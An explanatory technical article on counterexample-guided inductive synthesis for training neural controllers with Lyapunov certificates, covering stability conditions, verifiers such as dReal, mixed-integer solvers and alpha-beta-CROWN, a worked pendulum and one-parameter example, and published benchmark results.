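# Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) for neural controllers and its known failure modes

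## What does it mean to prove that a neural controller is stable?

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a method for building something, such as a program or a neural network, that must meet a requirement on every possible input. It alternates between fitting a candidate to a finite list of inputs and searching for new inputs on which the candidate fails. In control theory, researchers use it to train neural controllers, which are networks, usually small, that take in the state of a physical system such as a drone or a vehicle and output a control input such as a motor torque. Alongside the controller, they train a certificate, a second function whose properties, if proved, imply that the controlled system is stable or safe.

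Neural controllers often do well in experiments. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is not enough for driving, robotics and power systems, where engineers want a proof. They most often try to prove stability, which means that the system settles at its target from any starting state in some known set.

### The pendulum and its closed loop

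The usual small example is the inverted pendulum, a weight on a rod that a motor at the pivot has to balance upright. Its state x consists of two numbers, the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. The control input u is the motor's torque. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, compute the state one time step later as

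θ⁺ = θ + ω Δt

ω⁺ = ω + [(u − bω)/(ml²) + (g/l) sin θ] Δt

with mass m = 0.15, length l = 0.5, gravity g = 9.81, friction b = 0.1 and a time step Δt of 0.05. The sine term is gravity pulling the weight further from upright. The target state, which control theorists also call the equilibrium, is (0, 0): upright and at rest.

The problem's difficulty depends on the torque limit. Gravity exerts its largest torque, mgl, when the rod is horizontal, and here that is about 0.74. Several earlier methods allowed the motor 8.15 times that, enough to overcome gravity at any angle. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) also tests limits of 1.02 times mgl, which is barely enough to hold the rod horizontal, and one third of mgl. At the lowest limit, the motor can hold the pendulum still only within about 19 degrees of upright. Further out, a pendulum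 at rest starts to fall whatever the controller does.

A controller π supplies the torque as a function of the state, u = π(x). Yang and colleagues subtract the network's own output at the target and add the torque the target needs, then clip the result to the limits, so the controller is exactly right at the target before any training. Putting π into the equations of motion f removes the free input and leaves one rule,

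x⁺ = F(x) = f(x, π(x)),

which is the closed loop. Every statement about stability is a statement about F. If the controller can measure only the angle, Yang and colleagues train a further network, an observer, to estimate the full state. The closed loop then has four state variables: angle, velocity, and the error in the estimate of each.

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the textbook definitions. The target is stable if the state stays within any chosen distance of it, provided the state starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if states that start close enough also converge to it. The region of attraction (ROA) is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. For a nonlinear system, one usually cannot write this set down, so the practical aim is to find a large set and prove that it lies inside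 the ROA.

### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function lets us prove stability by checking a single step from each state, since simulating every starting state forever is impossible. It is a continuous function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and from any state x other than the target, it is smaller at the next state F(x) than at x. People often compare V to energy draining out of the system, but it need not be the physical energy, and the obvious candidate does not work for the pendulum.

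If V = θ² + ω² and the pendulum is at rest at θ = 0.1, no controller can make V fall in the next step. The angle cannot change during that step because ω is zero, and ω² cannot drop below zero. Adding a cross term fixes the problem at this state. With V = θ² + θω + ω², a torque of about −0.11 (well inside even the tightest limit above) brings the velocity to −0.05 and lowers V from 0.01 to 0.0075. The choice of V matters as much as the choice of controller, so researchers train the two together.

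Yang and colleagues build V so that two of the three requirements, being zero at the target and positive elsewhere, hold whatever the trained weights are. They then only need to prove that V decreases. Their V is either a quadratic form with a positive definite matrix, or the absolute difference between a network's output at x and at the target plus a term that grows with distance from the target.

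We lose little near the target by requiring a Lyapunov function, because Bof and colleagues prove that a smooth closed loop whose states converge exponentially fast always has one in some neighbourhood of the target. However, a given small network or quadratic form may not be able to represent that function, so a failed search for V is no evidence that the controller is unstable.

### The stability condition

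A verifier, the program that has to do the proving, typically works on boxes: a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. Researchers therefore fix a box B around the target, the region of interest. For the pendulum Shi and colleagues let both variables run from −12 to 12. Within B they look at a sublevel set, the states where V lies below a threshold ρ:

S = {x in B : V(x) < ρ}.

S is the candidate for the certified ROA. The condition that makes it one comes from Yang and colleagues, and later work has taken it over. At every state x in B,

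- either V(x) ≥ ρ,
- or V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and F(x) lies in B.

Here κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and V must fall by at least this fraction in each step. The proof that S lies in the region of attraction is short.

1. Take any x in S. Since V(x) < ρ, the condition guarantees that F(x) lies in B and that V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ. So F(x) is in S as well.
2. By repetition the state never leaves S, and after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, which tends to zero.
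3. Draw any small ball around the target. On the part of B outside the ball, V is continuous and positive, so it has a minimum above zero. Once V has dropped below that minimum, the state must be inside the ball. The ball was arbitrary, so the state converges to the target.

Yang and colleagues give the argument up to the exponential decrease of V. The continuity step is the one Bof and colleagues use in their general theorem. With κ = 0.1, V is below 1% of its starting value after 44 steps, or 2.2 seconds at the pendulum's time step.

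F(x) must stay in B because the conditions are checked only there. Otherwise, a state near the edge could step outside B to a point with lower V, and the proof would not cover what happens next.

Earlier methods imposed a stricter condition and certified a smaller region. They required V to fall at every state in the box B, then took the largest sublevel set that fitted inside B. Yang and colleagues compare the two conditions on a toy system with two state variables, where x⁺ = x + 0.1u, the controller is u = −x, V is the squared distance from the origin and B is the square from −1 to 1. Each step multiplies x by 0.9 and V by 0.81, so every state in the square converges to the origin. The newer condition certifies the whole square if ρ is just above 2. The older method certifies only the disc that touches the sides, about 79 per cent of the area. It also spends effort on states outside the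 sublevel set, for which it gives no guarantee. On a six-dimensional model of a quadrotor (a drone, here moving only in a vertical plane), Yang and colleagues found violations of the older condition throughout training and could not verify anything with it.

The newer condition can also hold when S is nearly empty. If V is large nearly everywhere, almost every state satisfies V(x) ≥ ρ, and few states are left in S. Shi and colleagues warn of this and add a training term that rewards a larger set. Calling a controller "certified" therefore means little without the size of the certified ROA. S can also understate the true region, since it is only a subset of it. In simulations of a pendulum with a looser torque limit, Yang and colleagues saw many trajectories converge from outside S.

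In continuous time, the rate of change of V along the motion, ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)), must be at most −κV(x) inside the sublevel set, and wherever that set meets a face of the box, the motion must not point out of the box. *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2017) notes that most textbooks treat only the continuous-time case. However, most of the neural controllers here run in discrete steps.

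Safety can be proved similarly, with a barrier function h that is non-negative exactly on a set of safe states. On that set, the rate of change of h along the system's motion must be at least −αh(x) for some positive constant α. A system that starts in the safe set then never leaves it, though it need not settle at any one state.

### One number per state

For training and for verification alike it helps to fold the whole condition into a single number. Shi and colleagues write it as

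viol(x) = min{ ρ − V(x), [V(F(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x)]₊ + (distance by which F(x) overshoots B) }

where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero and the overshoot is the sum over all state variables. This is the violation function. The minimum encodes the "or": one non-positive entry is enough. The sum encodes the "and", because two non-negative terms add up to zero only if both are zero. So viol(x) is positive exactly where the condition fails, and stability on S comes down to one inequality, viol(x) ≤ 0 for all x in B. There is no need to follow trajectories, since the proof above has already dealt with time.

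The condition is hard to prove because it must hold for all x, and a controller can pass at one state and fail at the next. In the earlier pendulum example, suppose κ = 0.1 and V is still θ² + θω + ω², with ρ well above the values of V below. The state (0.1, 0) passes easily because V falls by 25 per cent. The closed loop then moves to (0.1, −0.05), where V is 0.0075. From there, no torque can bring V below 0.00713, a fall of at most 4.9 per cent, but the condition requires 10 per cent. The violation function is therefore positive for any torque, at least about 0.0004, so (0.1, −0.05) is a counterexample.

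With κ = 0.04, this problem disappears. If the controller always picks the best torque, a few lines of algebra show that V⁺ never exceeds 0.9525 V at any state close enough to the target that this torque stays within the limit. The proof covers infinitely many states, and it works because V and the controller are simple formulas. When neural networks replace those formulas, nobody can do the algebra by hand.

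More testing alone cannot prove stability. A grid with a thousand values per variable has a million points for the pendulum and 10¹⁸ for the six-dimensional quadrotor, and both grids leave the states between their points unchecked. A finite sample can support a proof only with a guaranteed limit on how fast the violation function changes between samples. Shi and colleagues point out that some earlier work assumed such a limit existed without computing it.

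### What a verifier can return

A verifier takes the violation function and the box and returns one of three results. "Proved" means the condition holds at every state in the box. A counterexample is a state where the condition fails, which anyone can check by evaluating viol(x) there. "Undecided" means the verifier ran out of time or memory before reaching either result. α,β-CROWN, the neural network verifier that Li, Yang and Shi and their colleagues all use, labels these results "verified", "falsified" and "unknown".

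A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false condition, though it may fail to prove a true one. α,β-CROWN achieves soundness by computing proven upper bounds on the violation function over a box. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the box into smaller pieces. An undecided result can therefore mean either that the controller is unstable somewhere or that it is stable but hard to verify.

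A sound verifier proves only the statement it is given, including its equations of motion and numerical tolerances. Shi and colleagues assume that the equations are known exactly, and they verify a discrete-time version of the pendulum rather than the continuous system. Tolerances matter because both sides of the inequality V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) are zero at the target, which leaves a verifier no slack. An introductory example by Li and colleagues therefore lets the inequality fail by up to one millionth. With κ = 0.1, such a proof shows that V ends up at or below 0.00001, so it establishes convergence to a very small neighbourhood of the target, not to the target itself.

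In 2023, Wu and colleagues reported a verified controller for a planar vertical take-off drone with six state variables. They meant to check every state in the box from −1 to 1 except a small cube around the target, so the code should have checked all states whose largest coordinate was at least 0.1 in absolute value. Yang and colleagues found that the code tested the smallest coordinate instead, so it skipped every state with any coordinate within 0.1 of zero, which is 47 per cent of the box by volume. Wu and colleagues corrected the code, but with the correct region Yang and colleagues could no longer get the training to finish successfully.

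## How does the CEGIS loop work, step by step?

CEGIS comes from research on writing programs automatically. In the mid-2000s, a group at Berkeley and IBM worked on "sketching", in which a programmer writes most of a short program and leaves some constants blank for a computer to fill in. The programmer also supplies a slow but plainly correct version, and the finished program must agree with it on every input. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau et al., 2006) describes the method.

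One of their examples isolates the rightmost 0 in a binary word, so that 10100111 gives 00001000. A programmer may remember that there is a fast trick for this, with some additions, a negation and a bitwise "and", but forget the details. The sketch is then

~(x + ??) & (x + ??)

where ~ flips every bit, & keeps only the 1s that two words share, and ?? marks a blank. The right constants are 0 and 1. Adding 1 to 10100111 gives 10101000, and the only 1 this shares with the flipped original, 01011000, is in the wanted position.

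The task is to find constants c such that the sketch S(x, c) equals the correct output P(x) for every input x. This is hard because a single c has to work for all x. The 2006 algorithm splits the task into two easier searches and gives each to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a Boolean formula true or proves that there are none. The algorithm starts with one random input. One solver looks for constants that give the correct output on every input collected so far, and the other looks for an input on which those constants fail. If it finds one, the algorithm adds it to the collection and searches for constants again.

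If there is no failing input, the constants are right for all inputs. If no constants fit the collected inputs, the sketch has no solution. The loop must end because each round adds a new input, and a program that reads m bits has only 2ᵐ possible inputs.

In practice the loop usually ends much sooner. Solar-Lezama and colleagues used it to complete a program that reverses the bits of a 64-bit word, which required determining 522 unknown bits. The loop took 59 rounds, although the program has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs. Across their benchmarks, the number of rounds grew roughly with the number of unknown bits rather than with the number of inputs.

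*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) proposes the empirical hypothesis that, for most sketches, a few inputs covering the common case and the corner cases are enough to determine a solution. For part of the AES encryption cipher, the loop found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after analysing only 600 candidates. The paper also gives an exception, a program that adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table that the loop must fill in. Each input reveals one entry, so the loop needs all 256 inputs. The hypothesis is about programs that people actually want to write, and no theorem extends it to neural networks.

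The name CEGIS appears in *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (2008), where Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík generalise the algorithm to concurrent programs.

### From programs to Lyapunov functions

The search for a controller and a Lyapunov function has the same logical form. We want weights w such that viol(x) ≤ 0 for every state x in the box B. The weights replace the missing constants, and the states replace the inputs. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) traces the method from software to digital controllers for physical plants, and then to certificates made of neural networks.

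Some work on control keeps the candidates simple enough for the learner to solve its part of the problem exactly. In *Counter-example guided inductive synthesis of control Lyapunov functions for uncertain systems*, Masti, Fabiani and colleagues (2023) look for a quadratic V and a linear controller for linear systems whose coefficients are known only to lie in some set. A counterexample is a choice of coefficients for which the current controller and V fail, and the learner must find a new pair that works for all the coefficients collected so far. Standard solvers can settle this convex problem. If the learner finds no solution, no quadratic V with a linear controller exists within the limits they set.

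*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020), by Chang, Roohi and Gao, makes V a neural network and trains it together with the controller by gradient descent. This allows much richer functions, but makes the learner's failures hard to interpret. If gradient descent stalls while some sample still violates the condition, the cause may be a poor starting point or a bad step size, and a solution may well exist. The box also contains infinitely many states, so the counting argument showing that the sketching loop must end no longer applies.

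### The loop for a neural controller

In outline, the neural version runs as follows.

1. **Initialise.** Choose the box B, the plant equations f, starting weights w for the controller π and the Lyapunov function V, and a finite set D of sample states.
2. **Train.** Adjust w by gradient descent to reduce the violations at the states in D.
3. **Verify.** Hold w fixed and look for states anywhere in B with viol(x) > 0.
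4. **Stop** if the verifier proves that there are none, and return π, V and ρ.
5. **Add** any counterexamples to D and go back to step 2.

If the verifier returns "undecided", the learner has no new counterexample to add to its samples. One can then allow the verifier more time, continue training on the existing samples, or give up.

Yang and colleagues start with an empty D, so they first search for counterexamples before any training. They use a gradient attack, which starts at random states in the box B and runs gradient ascent on the violation function. They recompute the threshold ρ in every round because V changes during training. They set ρ to the lowest value of V they find on the boundary of B, multiplied by a factor γ greater than 1 so that the sublevel set can extend to the edges of B and beyond. They start with a small B and enlarge it as training proceeds.

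The quantity that step 2 minimises is the training loss. In the notation used so far, Yang and colleagues' loss is

L(w) = Σ [viol(x)]₊ + c₁ Σ [V(z)/ρ − 1]₊ + c₂ ‖w‖₁ + c₃ L_obs

where the first sum runs over the counterexamples x in D, the second over some chosen states z, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants. (They also put a weight on the overshoot inside viol.)

The first term is the counterexample loss, which is zero once every state in D satisfies the condition. The second term is meant to enlarge the certified ROA. The volume of the sublevel set has no formula to differentiate, so Yang and colleagues pick states z that the set should contain and penalise V for being above ρ there. The third term, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, keeps the networks from reacting too sharply to small changes in the state, which makes the later proof easier. The last term, used only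 if an observer has to estimate the state, measures the error in the observer's prediction of the next state. Yang and colleagues found that training can easily diverge without it.

Gradient descent can reduce the loss at a counterexample by changing the controller, so that V is lower at the next state F(x), or by reshaping V, so that it decreases along the existing step. Changing the controller requires differentiating through the plant equations as well as the network, so the learner needs a differentiable model of the plant. The learner makes both kinds of change at once, and either can create a new violation at a state outside D, so the verifier must check the whole box again.

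Other losses differ mainly in which states they penalise. Chang, Roohi and Gao call theirs the Lyapunov risk. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses a discrete-time form in which the penalty for a failed decrease is

[V(F(x)) − V(x) + δ]₊

with a margin δ ≥ 0, so that V has to fall by at least δ before the penalty disappears. This applies at any sampled state, including those with V(x) ≥ ρ, where Yang and colleagues' counterexample loss is zero.

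The loop can also search over the plant's parameters along with its state. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) trains a controller for a plant whose equations depend on a varying parameter. It samples states and parameter values together and keeps the counterexamples in a buffer for training. This produces a working controller and a candidate V over the whole region of interest, and a further training stage then enlarges the region of attraction.

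### What a run without counterexamples proves

If a sound verifier returns "proved", then viol(x) ≤ 0 at every state in B, and by the argument of the previous section, the closed loop converges to the target from every state in S. The argument uses only the final weights, so it holds however the learner chose its samples, and even if its gradients were wrong or it stopped too early. A faulty learner can waste time on candidates that fail, but it cannot make a sound verifier accept a false one. Abate admits that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier seems unintuitive, though the combination works on many different problems.

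We still have to trust the verifier, the plant equations and the statement we gave the verifier to prove. The mistake in Wu and colleagues' drone code was in that statement.

"No counterexample" can also describe a much weaker result. *PolarNet* (2026) summarises the usual scheme as a learner paired with a "falsifier", where the controller "is considered stable" when no counterexample can be found. That conclusion is justified only if the search covers every state in the box. A gradient attack tries a limited number of starting points, so it may miss a violation that exists.

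Yang and colleagues therefore use the attack only during training, and run α,β-CROWN on the finished model. At this stage they also search for the largest threshold ρ they can certify. They first try the ρ from training. If the proof succeeds, they raise ρ by a fixed factor until a proof fails. If it fails, they lower ρ until one succeeds. Then they repeatedly halve the interval between the highest success and the lowest failure. A lower ρ is never harder to satisfy, since it only removes states from the set on which V has to fall. So a failed proof at this stage doesn't necessarily mean the model needs more training, because the same weights may still support a smaller certified ROA.

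### A complete run with one parameter

A plant with one state variable and a controller with one trainable number is small enough to follow by hand. Let

x⁺ = x + 0.5x³ + u, with u = −kx.

Without control, the state moves away from the target, x = 0, and moves faster the further away it is. The learner chooses k, the strength of the controller's correction. V = x² stays fixed to keep the example short. B is the interval from −1 to 1, κ = 0.19, and ρ = 3. V never exceeds 1 on B, which is below ρ, so the candidate for the certified ROA is all of B.

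The closed loop multiplies the state by a factor that depends on x:

F(x) = (1 + 0.5x² − k) x.

V is therefore multiplied by the square of that factor. The condition requires V(F(x)) ≤ 0.81 V(x), which at any x other than 0 means

|1 + 0.5x² − k| ≤ 0.9.

If this holds, the next state is closer to the target than x was, so it is also in B. At any one state x, the condition allows k from 0.1 + 0.5x² to 1.9 + 0.5x². The lower limit is strictest at the ends of the box, where it is 0.6, and the upper limit gets stricter towards the target, where it approaches 1.9. So the condition holds on all of B exactly when k is between 0.6 and 1.9. The learner doesn't have this range as an input, because it is given only the samples.

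Suppose the sample set D contains only the state x = 0.2, and the learner always picks the smallest allowed k, which gives the gentlest controller. At x = 0.2, the condition allows k from 0.12 to 1.92, so the learner picks k = 0.12.

The verifier now checks the whole box. With k = 0.12, the factor is 0.88 + 0.5x², which is at most 0.9 only if |x| ≤ 0.2, so the condition fails everywhere further out and fails worst at the ends. The verifier returns x = 1, where the next state is 1.38 and V rises from 1 to about 1.90. The violation function adds the excess in V, 1.90 − 0.81 = 1.09, to the overshoot past the edge of the box, 0.38, for a total of about 1.47.

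Starting from x = 1, the state diverges under this controller, going to 1.38, then to 2.53, and continuing to grow. Some other counterexamples are less serious. If the state starts between 0.2 and about 0.49, it converges to the target, but V at first falls by less than the required 19 per cent. A counterexample shows only that the condition fails, and the condition is stricter than stability.

The learner adds x = 1 to D. The two samples together allow k from 0.6 to 1.92, and the learner picks the smallest value, 0.6. The factor becomes 0.4 + 0.5x². For any x in B, x² is between 0 and 1, so the factor is between 0.4 and 0.9 and V falls by at least 19 per cent. The verifier can prove this from the range of x², without testing individual states. The loop ends after two rounds, with a proof that every trajectory starting in B converges.

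In this run, x = 1 was the corner case of Solar-Lezama's hypothesis, because any k large enough for x = 1 is large enough for all of B. However, the two samples still allow some incorrect values, such as k = 1.92, which fails close to the target. A learner that always took the largest allowed value would never finish, because every nonzero sample x permits a k slightly above 1.9.

A neural learner moves k a little at a time by gradient descent on the loss, rather than solving for the allowed range of k. After the first counterexample, it would start from k = 0.12, where the violation at x = 1 falls by 3.76 per unit increase in k. With a step size of 0.1, k moves to about 0.50 and then to about 0.80. Both samples now satisfy the condition, so the loss is zero and training stops. The verifier can prove this k correct too, with some margin.

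### How it differs from random sampling and adversarial training

One could train on many random states with the same loss and no verifier. *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics* (2021) points out that a true Lyapunov function has zero empirical Lyapunov risk on a sample of any size or distribution. But zero risk on a sample does not guarantee a true Lyapunov function. In the example, k = 0.12 has zero loss on the sample x = 0.2 but is unstable elsewhere.

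More random samples reduce the error but do not remove it. If the learner that takes the smallest allowed k trains on N random states from B, the sample furthest from the target determines k, and the condition fails at every state further out. On average, these states make up a fraction 1/(N + 1) of the box, or about 0.1 per cent with a thousand samples, whereas CEGIS removed the error with two samples. This learner is a bad case for random sampling, though, because one that took the middle of the allowed range would pick k = 1.02 from x = 0.2 alone, which is correct for all of B. Random training can therefore find a good controller, but a verifier is needed to confirm that the controller is good.

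When a proof relies on samples, counterexamples can also reduce the number needed. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga, 2025) studies systems whose equations are unknown, with a given limit on how fast the dynamics can change between samples. An earlier method took 9 million evenly spaced samples to prove that one system with two state variables was stable. The new method samples more densely only where the proof fails, and in the best case it needs less than 0.01 per cent as many samples as the earlier one. It certifies existing systems and does not train neural controllers, so the figure does not measure how much CEGIS saves in training.

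Adversarial training is closer to CEGIS. Researchers developed it to make image classifiers robust. They use gradient ascent to find the small change to a training image that increases the loss most, then train the network on the changed image. Both methods try to minimise, over the weights, the worst violation over a set of inputs. But as Shi and colleagues note, work on robustness usually considers a small neighbourhood of each training example, while a stability proof has to cover the whole box. In the example, if an attack is restricted to states within 0.05 of x = 0.2, the worst state it finds is x = 0.25. Training on that state raises k only from 0.12 to about 0.13, and the closed loop still diverges from x = 1.

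CEGIS keeps its counterexamples, whereas adversarial training usually generates new attacks for each batch and then discards them. If a later update violates the condition again at an old counterexample, the loss goes up and the learner can correct it. Yang and colleagues' training stage is essentially adversarial training over a whole box, with stored counterexamples. That stage alone would guarantee no more than adversarial training does for images, and their proof of stability comes entirely from the verification they run afterwards.

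## What finds the counterexamples, and does the choice matter?

Yang and colleagues search for counterexamples with a gradient attack and run a formal verifier only after training. Earlier, between 2019 and 2023, researchers who wanted a proof usually ran a sound verifier in every round, both to find states to train on and to eventually certify the controller. The verifier's speed therefore limited the systems they could handle.

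### SMT solvers

SMT solvers (short for satisfiability modulo theories) extend the SAT solvers of program sketching to formulas about numbers. In *Neural Lyapunov Control*, Chang, Roohi and Gao use an SMT solver called dReal, which can handle sines as well as the tanh functions inside their networks. Their plants run in continuous time, so they have dReal look for a state x in the region with

Σ xᵢ² ≥ ε and (V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0),

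where V̇ is the rate at which V changes along the motion. If there is no such state, V is positive and falls everywhere in the region, except perhaps in a ball of radius √ε around the target.

dReal gives one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" is a proof that no such state exists. Otherwise it returns a state that satisfies a slightly loosened version of the formula, and a constant δ sets how much looser. That state may be a false alarm, where the condition does hold but only by a margin smaller than δ. Chang, Roohi and Gao add it to the training set anyway, since an extra sample cannot make a later proof wrong.

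The one-parameter example from the previous section shows why they need the ball. With k = 0.8, the controller is correct on the whole box, and V(F(x)) − 0.81V(x) is about −0.77x² near the target. If δ is 0.01, the margin is smaller than δ at every state within about 0.11 of the target, so a solver like dReal may report a false counterexample there. More training cannot fix this, because the margin shrinks to zero at the target for any V. Excluding a ball slightly larger than that radius fixes it, but the proof then doesn't cover the states inside the ball. For their final checks, Chang, Roohi and Gao used a radius of 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for their other systems.

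Those other systems were a vehicle following a circular path (two state variables), a two-link balancing robot (four) and a hovering ducted fan that models a landing aircraft (six). Assuming the paper's unlabelled times are in seconds, the pendulum needed 25.5 seconds of learning and 0.6 seconds of dReal, while the two-link robot needed 6,000 and 458. The verifier took a small part of the total time in these runs, but the controllers were almost always linear, which keeps the formulas short. For the fan and the robot, the authors also relaxed the conditions slightly once learning had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so these two results are weaker than the pendulum's.

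Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) had less success when they reran the method in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*. On a pendulum with a torque limit of 8.15 times mgl, it took 519 seconds on average and succeeded in 20 per cent of runs. On a cart-pole (a pole balanced on a moving cart, with four state variables), it never succeeded. dReal became so slow that one run completed only 167 checks in two hours. Neural networks weren't the only cause, because dReal also failed to finish within two hours when checking a linear LQR controller, the standard textbook design, on the cart-pole for states between 0.1 and 0.15 from the target.

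Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, avoid both the false alarms and the ball by using only polynomials. Their plants are polynomial and each neuron squares its input, so V is a polynomial too. For polynomials, the SMT solver Z3 can decide exactly whether a counterexample exists, with no δ, and the proof holds all the way to the target. They search only for a Lyapunov function and do not train a controller.

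On four systems with two or three state variables, they proved stability out to a radius of at least 100, and in one case found the function in 0.3 seconds. Chang, Roohi and Gao's method timed out on the same systems beyond a radius of 1. But the exact approach slows down quickly as V becomes more complex. Adding a second layer of squaring neurons raises the degree of the polynomial from two to four. At radius 100, a single layer of 200 neurons took two minutes, while two layers with seven neurons in total timed out.

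Abate and colleagues also noticed that the learner tends to overfit when it receives one or two counterexamples at a time. It fixes little beyond those states, so the verifier returns a long series of new counterexamples close by. The researchers therefore add 20 random states from the neighbourhood of each counterexample. These states need not be counterexamples themselves, but they give the learner more information about the area around the failure.

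This line of work became a software tool, Fossil. In *Fossil 2.0*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) describe a version that also trains neural controllers, handles discrete time, and covers requirements such as reaching a goal while avoiding an unsafe set. Users can choose Z3, dReal or CVC5 as the SMT solver. The tool has dedicated routines for passing information between learner and verifier, and Edwards and colleagues say the loop's performance depends on this exchange. They also say the first version was faster and more robust than Chang, Roohi and Gao's code in earlier benchmarks. For controllers, they add a training term that rewards motion back towards the target, regardless of the current certificate.

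### Mixed-integer programming

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, take advantage of a property of ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron passes a positive input through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the whole network is linear in pieces. Suppose a neuron has input y, output w, and known limits L < 0 < U on y. Then four linear inequalities and one variable β, which must be 0 or 1, describe it exactly:

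w ≥ 0, w ≥ y, w ≤ Uβ, w ≤ y − L(1 − β).

If β is 1, they force w = y, and if β is 0, they force w = 0. Writing out every neuron this way turns the search for the worst violation in the box into a mixed-integer program (MIP), a problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers can solve it to proven optimality. If the largest violation is zero, the condition holds throughout the box. If it is positive, the learner gets the worst counterexample, along with others the solver found along the way.

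The drawback is that the plant must also be piecewise linear, so Dai and colleagues train another network to approximate the plant's equations, and their proof applies to that approximation. For a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, they had to use a fairly inaccurate approximation (a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, against 10⁻⁶ for their smaller systems) because a better one would have been too large for the solver. When they simulated the controller with the original equations, V sometimes rose. The drone still reached its target, but the certificate does not prove that it always will.

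Dai and colleagues tried two ways of using the counterexamples. The ordinary loop adds them to a training set, while the alternative keeps no training set and takes gradient steps on the weights to reduce the worst violation. On small boxes, the ordinary loop averaged 8.4 seconds for the pendulum, and the alternative averaged 224 seconds. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, both took about 16 minutes, not counting two runs in which the ordinary loop timed out. On the 12-variable quadrotor, the ordinary loop had not finished after five days, while the alternative took about 66 hours.

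The authors suspect overfitting again, because a few counterexamples cover a two-dimensional box reasonably well but leave most of a 12-dimensional one empty. They call the comparison inconclusive, and the largest case rests on only three runs. Still, it suggests that finding the worst counterexample in every round does not by itself make the ordinary loop converge. The search is also slow, because in the worst case the solver's time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. On larger boxes, the pendulum took up to three hours and the planar quadrotor a day. The resulting quadrotor controller stabilised 9,996 of 10,000 random starting states in simulations with the original equations, compared with 8,078 for an LQR controller.

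### Adding a gradient search

Wu and colleagues keep the mixed-integer solver but do not require the plant to be piecewise linear. They divide the region into smaller boxes and, on each box, find linear lower and upper bounds on the plant's equations. The solver then checks every motion that fits between the bounds. These include the real motion, so a proof holds for the actual plant. If the solver finds a counterexample that the real equations do not produce, they split the box and tighten the bounds.

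They too leave out a neighbourhood of the target, but they work out how this weakens the guarantee. Outside the neighbourhood, they require V to be positive and to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ in each step. A trajectory that starts at x₀ in the certified region must then enter the neighbourhood within about V(x₀)/ζ steps, or V would become negative. They also prove that the state eventually stays within any chosen distance of the target if the neighbourhood is small enough and the controller's output at the target is close enough to the correct value.

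Their second change was to search for counterexamples during training by running gradient descent from random states to find places where V fails to decrease or is not positive. This takes much less computation than solving a mixed-integer program. They call the solver only after a fixed number of training steps. If it proves the conditions, the loop ends. Otherwise, its counterexamples join a permanent set used in every later training step, while those from the gradient search go into a buffer that the learner samples at random.

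Wu and colleagues removed each half in turn to measure its contribution. Without the gradient search, the pendulum task took more than 300 seconds instead of 8, and the success rate fell from 100 to 80 per cent. For a vehicle tracking a path, the time rose from about 10 seconds to more than 550, and only 10 per cent of runs succeeded. These runs had time limits, so the lower success rates may only mean that the slower loop completed fewer rounds, not that the solver's counterexamples are worse to train on.

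They then put the gradient search back and replaced the mixed-integer solver with dReal. The path-tracking vehicle appears twice because they started its controller once from LQR and once from reinforcement learning (RL).

| System | State variables | With mixed-integer solver | With dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.1 s, 100% success | 6.0 s, 100% success |
| Path tracking, RL start | 2 | 14 s, 100% success | 600 s, 0% success |
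| Path tracking, LQR start | 2 | 9.8 s, 100% success | 421 s, 60% success |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.9 hours, 100% success | over 2 hours, 0% success |

(The main text of the paper gives 1.6 hours for the cart-pole rather than 0.9.) On the pendulum, where sin θ is the only nonlinear term in the plant, dReal was as good as the specialised solver. On everything else it was far slower or failed. So the choice of verifier mattered a lot even when gradient search found most of the counterexamples, because the loop could not end until the verifier finished a proof.

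The paper also reports success on the planar vertical take-off drone, PVTOL, after 13 hours on average. That result is invalid because of the coding error described earlier: the code excluded nearly half of the box, not the 0.0001 per cent stated in the paper. The verifier ran in the loop and worked correctly, but it checked the wrong region. The cart-pole is therefore the largest system for which Wu and colleagues have a valid certificate.

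### Verifying once, after training

Yang and colleagues removed the formal verifier from the loop. They also replaced the mixed-integer solver with α,β-CROWN, which runs on GPUs.

A crude version of its bounding and splitting is easy to do by hand. In the one-parameter example with k = 0.8, the next state from any x between 0.5 and 1 is (0.2 + 0.5x²)x, which is at most 0.7, so V(F(x)) is at most 0.49. On the same box, 0.81V(x) is at least 0.2025. This bounds V(F(x)) − 0.81V(x) by 0.2875, which is too loose to show that V(F(x)) is below 0.81V(x). Splitting the box at 0.75 tightens the bounds. In the lower half, V(F(x)) is at most 0.131, which is less than 0.2025, so the condition holds there. In the upper half, the bound on the difference is still slightly positive, at 0.034, but one more split is enough to prove the condition on both pieces.

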